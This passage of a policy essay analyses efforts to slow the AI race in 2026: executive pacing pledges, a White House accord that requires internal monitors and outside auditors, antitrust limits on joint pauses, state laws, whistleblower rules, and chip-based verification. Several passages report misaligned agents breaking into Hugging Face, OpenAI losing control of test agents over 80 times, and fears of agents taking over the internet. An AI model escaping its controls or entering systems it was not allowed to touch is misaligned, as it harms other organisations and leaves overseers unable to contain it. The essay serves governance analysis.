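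It also affects how much weight to give different statements. An employee who reports that a manager shortened a test because of a rival's launch is describing racing, even if the manager was wrong about the rival. An employee who says that competitors or the Chinese government would never slow down is usually repeating what others have said. Even a thousand signatures on such a statement would add little evidence, because most of the signers know only their own company. Coxon's comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic is stronger evidence on this point because he worked at both.

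The critique is limited because ÓhÉigeartaigh doubts that countries are racing, but companies may still be competing to launch first. Staff could also hardly ask for help with competitive pressure without mentioning it. Public statements can also help each side trust the other. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google who signed the pacing letter, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in both countries and at all the companies see that the others want to slow down too.

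## Attempts to bind developers by agreement and by law

On 12 September 2026 the heads of four rival developers said publicly that AI should advance more slowly. Such statements can help in a stag hunt, where each side is willing to cooperate if it expects the others to. But a company that hears them still needs to know whom the promise binds, what will be checked, who will check it and what the penalty is for breaking it. Better technical safeguards cannot settle these points, so it is fair to judge proposed and adopted agreements and laws by whether they do.

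### What the chief executives promised

The statements began with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from their faults, but that he had since changed his mind for two reasons. AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. He also feared that agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

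Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators lasting access to the company, much like an employee's, whatever its rivals did. The evaluators could then check whether it kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. The limits on speed, however, depended on companies in democratic countries agreeing to them together, and some kinds of agreement would need government support. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) also quotes Amodei's warning that Chinese projects would pull ahead if American companies slowed down by more than their lead.

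The other three executives endorsed the essay within hours. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), only Altman added a specific commitment.

| Executive | Position on a slower pace | Specific commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Proposed it | Evaluators inside the company |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed, and saw no need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption | Evaluators inside the company |
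| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Agreed | None reported |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Called the direction correct, with details still to work out | None reported |

Three days earlier, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI had promised to slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, if continuing would pose an unacceptable risk. That promise does not depend on what rivals do, but OpenAI decides for itself which risks are unacceptable. The company also asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements and said it would work with other developers on voluntary standards in the meantime.

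Outsiders can confirm that evaluators have arrived at a company, but not that the company is moving more slowly than it otherwise would have. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. According to Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, they might not because each fears the other would take advantage, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars. Altman did postpone OpenAI's sale, citing safety work. The delay is better evidence of intent than an endorsement on social media because OpenAI gave up something valuable, although a company can have several reasons for delaying a share sale.

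Anthropic had begun working with its evaluators by November, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Their independence is open to question. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A firm that earns $200 million a year from one client has a strong reason to keep that client happy, as the auditors in Gujarat did when factories chose and paid them. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but the magazine also objects to it because some of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. This tie is weaker because Anthropic does not control the money.

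### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Each agreed to four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor models during training and use for dangerous abilities, and keep them from hacking other systems.
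- An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The accord might have helped before the Hugging Face break-in. An auditor who asked which activities had no monitor could have found the gap in OpenAI's hacking tests. If employees did warn executives about the gap, as The New York Times reported, a board committee might have heard the warning too, though it would still have had to treat the gap as more important than the launch date.

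Signatories face no penalty for ignoring the accord, which Trump called morally binding. He said that AI companies should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor prescribes a testing method, so each company can choose its own. The heads of Microsoft and the chip maker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord also does not limit the speed of development, and Gan expects its audits to lower risk somewhat without slowing the race.

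Two months later the companies were still making arrangements. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they agreed at a meeting on 3 December to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December. They promised minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committees meet by then. A federal task force is preparing a separate report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the task force has 120 days from its creation on 4 October, so the report is due at the start of February.

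### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Rivals that agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law. US courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. A few kinds are illegal however good the motive, such as agreements to restrict output. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause could fall into this category, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

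Safety may not be a good defence even if a court weighs the benefits. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the law is based on the assumption that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who are neither buyers nor sellers. But a company's lawyers still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

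Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme that shows where the legal risk arises. If a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it, and the other developers stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. Felstead compares several versions:

| How the companies arrange the pause | Legal risk | Assurance that rivals will pause |
|---|---|---|
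| Each decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement | Little |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor | Moderate | More |
| All sign an agreement with one another | High | Most |

The last column is an inference from the models of racing. The features that make a pause dependable, such as a duty to notify rivals and a penalty for cheating, also help a court establish that competitors made an agreement.

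On 18 September, before the developers had signed anything, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, accusing them of an illegal agreement to slow down that would make their subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the subscribers treat the executives' statements of 12 September as the core of the agreement and say it began with the pacing letter in July. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, but in Gan's model such lone restraint does far less than a common rule.

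Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI saw no need for one. The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that OpenAI had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission and helps lead the federal AI task force, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for an exemption and new regulations at the same time.

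This disagreement is partly about which conversations people mean. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, companies can share information about attacks, weaknesses and defences with little antitrust risk, and US authorities approved similar sharing for cybersecurity in 2014. Talks about release dates, investment in training or the pace of development are much closer to an agreement on output. OpenAI and Amodei can therefore both be right, since discussing safety may need no waiver even if companies need government support to agree on limits to speed.

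Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but thought guidance from the authorities would help. One noted that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition. Another suggested a business review letter, in which the Department of Justice states whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The department's antitrust chief has offered to meet any developer with a concern.

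Guidance can show how the authorities intend to use their powers, but it does not stop a subscriber or a state from suing. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* adds that existing law protects joint research only partially. A statute would remove most of the problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution, though the least likely in the near term. Developers would therefore have a reason to want a government to set the limit even if they trusted one another completely.

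### Laws that hold developers to their own rules

The American state laws require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but they do not limit how fast those developers develop AI. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 and gives developers 15 days to report an incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives them 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in 2027. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits, the first such requirement in any state, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

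California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine it up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which earn $1 million in less than a day and $3 million in less than three. If launching a month early were worth $100 million to a developer and regulators caught half of all violations, a fine would have to exceed $200 million to remove the incentive to break the law. The fine alone is too small to matter to a company in a close race, though several violations, bad publicity and angry customers would add to the cost.

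SB 53 also leaves developers to write most of the rules they must follow. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for risks from hacking, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to give each risk a level from one to three. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* reports that the group found no published levels for GPT-5.6, its preview version or GPT-6 Astra.

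OpenAI replied that it complies with the law and publishes its results in its safety reports. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra's hacking ability Critical. When it announced the newer framework, OpenAI (2026) described the older one as the foundation of its approach. OpenAI's answer is reasonable for hacking, where the two frameworks overlap, but weaker for loss of control, because the Midas Project says that the Preparedness Framework does not assess that risk separately. The dispute concerns missing ratings, so it does not show that OpenAI skipped the underlying tests.

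A company that faces this kind of complaint can avoid the next one by testing more or by promising less. Developers already weaken their promises as they become harder to keep, and a law that punishes only broken promises gives them another reason to do so. The audits in Illinois should make it easier to find out whether a company has kept its promises, but they would do less to strengthen a framework that requires too little.

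The European Union has gone further in specifying what developers should do. Its AI Act places binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to meet them. The code names the same four risks as OpenAI's newer framework. It requires outside evaluators unless the model closely resembles one already judged safe, or the company has tried and failed to find qualified evaluators. Under the Act, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the fine could be $600 million, enough to outweigh the gain in the invented example. But the code does not limit how fast a developer may improve its models either.

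Congress has not yet passed a law on frontier AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies, make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others, and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. It is the closest of the three to the common rule in Gan's model, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban the most advanced AI.

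In his November essay, Amodei also calls for speed limits set by law. He lists five principles for legislation, including outside audits and a limit to prevent AI from completely taking over its own development. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei presents these principles as a minimum and opposes a broad federal ban on state laws.

### Protection for staff who report dangers

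Regulators can't punish violations they don't know about, and employees often learn of them first. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law. These employees may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

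If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. In disputes like the one between OpenAI and its three former researchers, where outsiders can't tell a real reason from a pretext, this could help by making the company produce its evidence in court.

However, the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a missing monitor may not qualify. The statute also doesn't list outside evaluators or journalists among the people to whom employees may report. Korbak's conversations with METR would probably need protection from another law, even though METR was investigating OpenAI at the company's invitation. A rule that protects staff who speak to an approved evaluator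 would fill this gap and make evaluators inside companies more useful.

### What governments can do without a new law

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in, using laws that are not specific to AI. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports two claims. The first is that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems. The second is that unsafe testing was a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a whole community. If courts accept the second claim, a developer could be liable for dangers to people who never bought its product, which market incentives give it little reason to reduce.

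The requested penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, a defendant would owe $200,000. A court order requiring OpenAI to change how it tests its models, or to give up profits from unsafe practices, would cost it much more.

According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found. A company that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents than a careless rival, and if each one becomes evidence in court, companies have a reason to monitor less. A rule that punishes companies more severely for hidden incidents than for reported ones would reduce that incentive. No court has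 yet decided whether OpenAI broke the law.

The suit also suggests that voluntary promises could have some legal force. The accord itself has no penalties, but a company that signs it and misleads the public about following it might face a similar claim under consumer protection law.

The federal government has already used stronger powers. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found it had similar capabilities. The government can therefore stop a finished model quickly, but it made these decisions one company at a time, and developers can plan for a published threshold more easily than for an official's judgement. These decisions also depend on an administration whose president has called the danger of an AI takeover a hoax.

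### What one country could verify about another

American laws do not bind developers in China. Amodei suggests starting with agreements that require each side to give up little, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then trying to agree on tests before release. A "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder to agree on. He compares such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

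*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, argues that the comparison with missile treaties fails because satellites could count missiles, but nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from a distance. A data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The column offers a different example, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them.

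An AI treaty could begin with what inspectors can see. Large data centres need buildings, cooling and a lot of electricity, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips. Inspectors could learn more if they had access to the chips. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposes that each chip occasionally save a copy of part of the model it is working on. The developer would keep records of its training runs, and inspectors would check the saved copies against those records. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly build up a large supply.

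This would work best for large training runs. A run that occupies 30,000 chips for three months would be hard to hide, but if better methods halve the computing power needed every year, the same result would take fewer than 2,000 chips after four years. Inspectors who count chips also cannot see a new idea that makes training more efficient. A limit on training alone could miss a large part of self-improvement, because AI agents doing research use computing power in much the same way as a chatbot serving customers.

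Verification would also matter less if a country thought a breach was worth the risk. The New Indian Express column describes a model of two rivals in which the one behind may use the leader's pause to catch up. In that model, the follower stops doing so when it comes to believe that a catastrophe would do it more harm than it had thought, but restricting its supply of chips does not have the same effect. On this account, the incident hotline that the White House agreed with China could be useful even though it does not verify anything, because each side may take the danger more seriously after hearing about the other's accidents.

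China's leaders would also have to believe that the aim is safety. Amodei's essay calls for measures to widen the American lead, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that Chinese state media dismissed the proposal as a response to Chinese competition. A longer lead gives American developers more room to slow down, by Amodei's reasoning, but measures to extend it may make China less willing to slow down with them.

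### Whom the rules would protect

Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, shares Ferguson's suspicion of the companies' motives and accused established firms of shaping regulation to their own advantage. The economist George Stigler argued long ago that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. Regulation could favor large AI companies through the cost of complying. A $10 million annual audit would take 2% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.05% for one that earns $20 billion.

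In a reply reproduced by The Code, someone from Anthropic says that the company tries to design rules that slow the leaders and help smaller competitors. SB 53's main duties do not apply to companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and Anthropic would limit only the best models while letting others catch up. Lawfare notes that startups dispute whether revenue thresholds spare them the burden. Limiting the best models would also help the leaders in one respect, because challengers could catch up with them but not overtake them. Even so, these concerns are a better reason to design the rules carefully than to have none, especially if independent officials set the thresholds.

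Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition can create a race to the bottom, but asks why the public should trust the leading company to decide how fast all of them develop AI. This is an argument against private agreements and for public rules. The subscribers' lead lawyer similarly warns that AI could get out of control if companies manage safety through private agreements that serve their own interests.

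Slower progress also means that some people die who could have been saved. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose more advanced AI would save two million lives a year. A one-year delay would then lead to two million deaths. To prevent as many expected deaths, it would have to lower the chance of a catastrophe that killed all eight billion people by at least 0.025 percentage points. Many people who take the risk seriously would expect a year of safety work to achieve more than that. But the gain depends on using the year well, and a delay that only postponed the same danger would save nobody. The calculation also ignores all other harms and benefits.

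The danger of handing the lead to less careful rivals depends on how much developers slow down. If American developers were six months ahead and slowed to half speed while Chinese developers continued at full speed, they would lose their lead in a year. At 80% speed, the lead would last two and a half years. It would last longer if the followers got much of their progress from the leader's ideas, as in Gan's model of two countries, because they would slow down too. Sacks's objection is therefore strong against a long pause by one country but much weaker against a modest slowdown. Even a modest slowdown gives rivals time to catch up, so American developers could not sustain one indefinitely without an agreement that China accepts.
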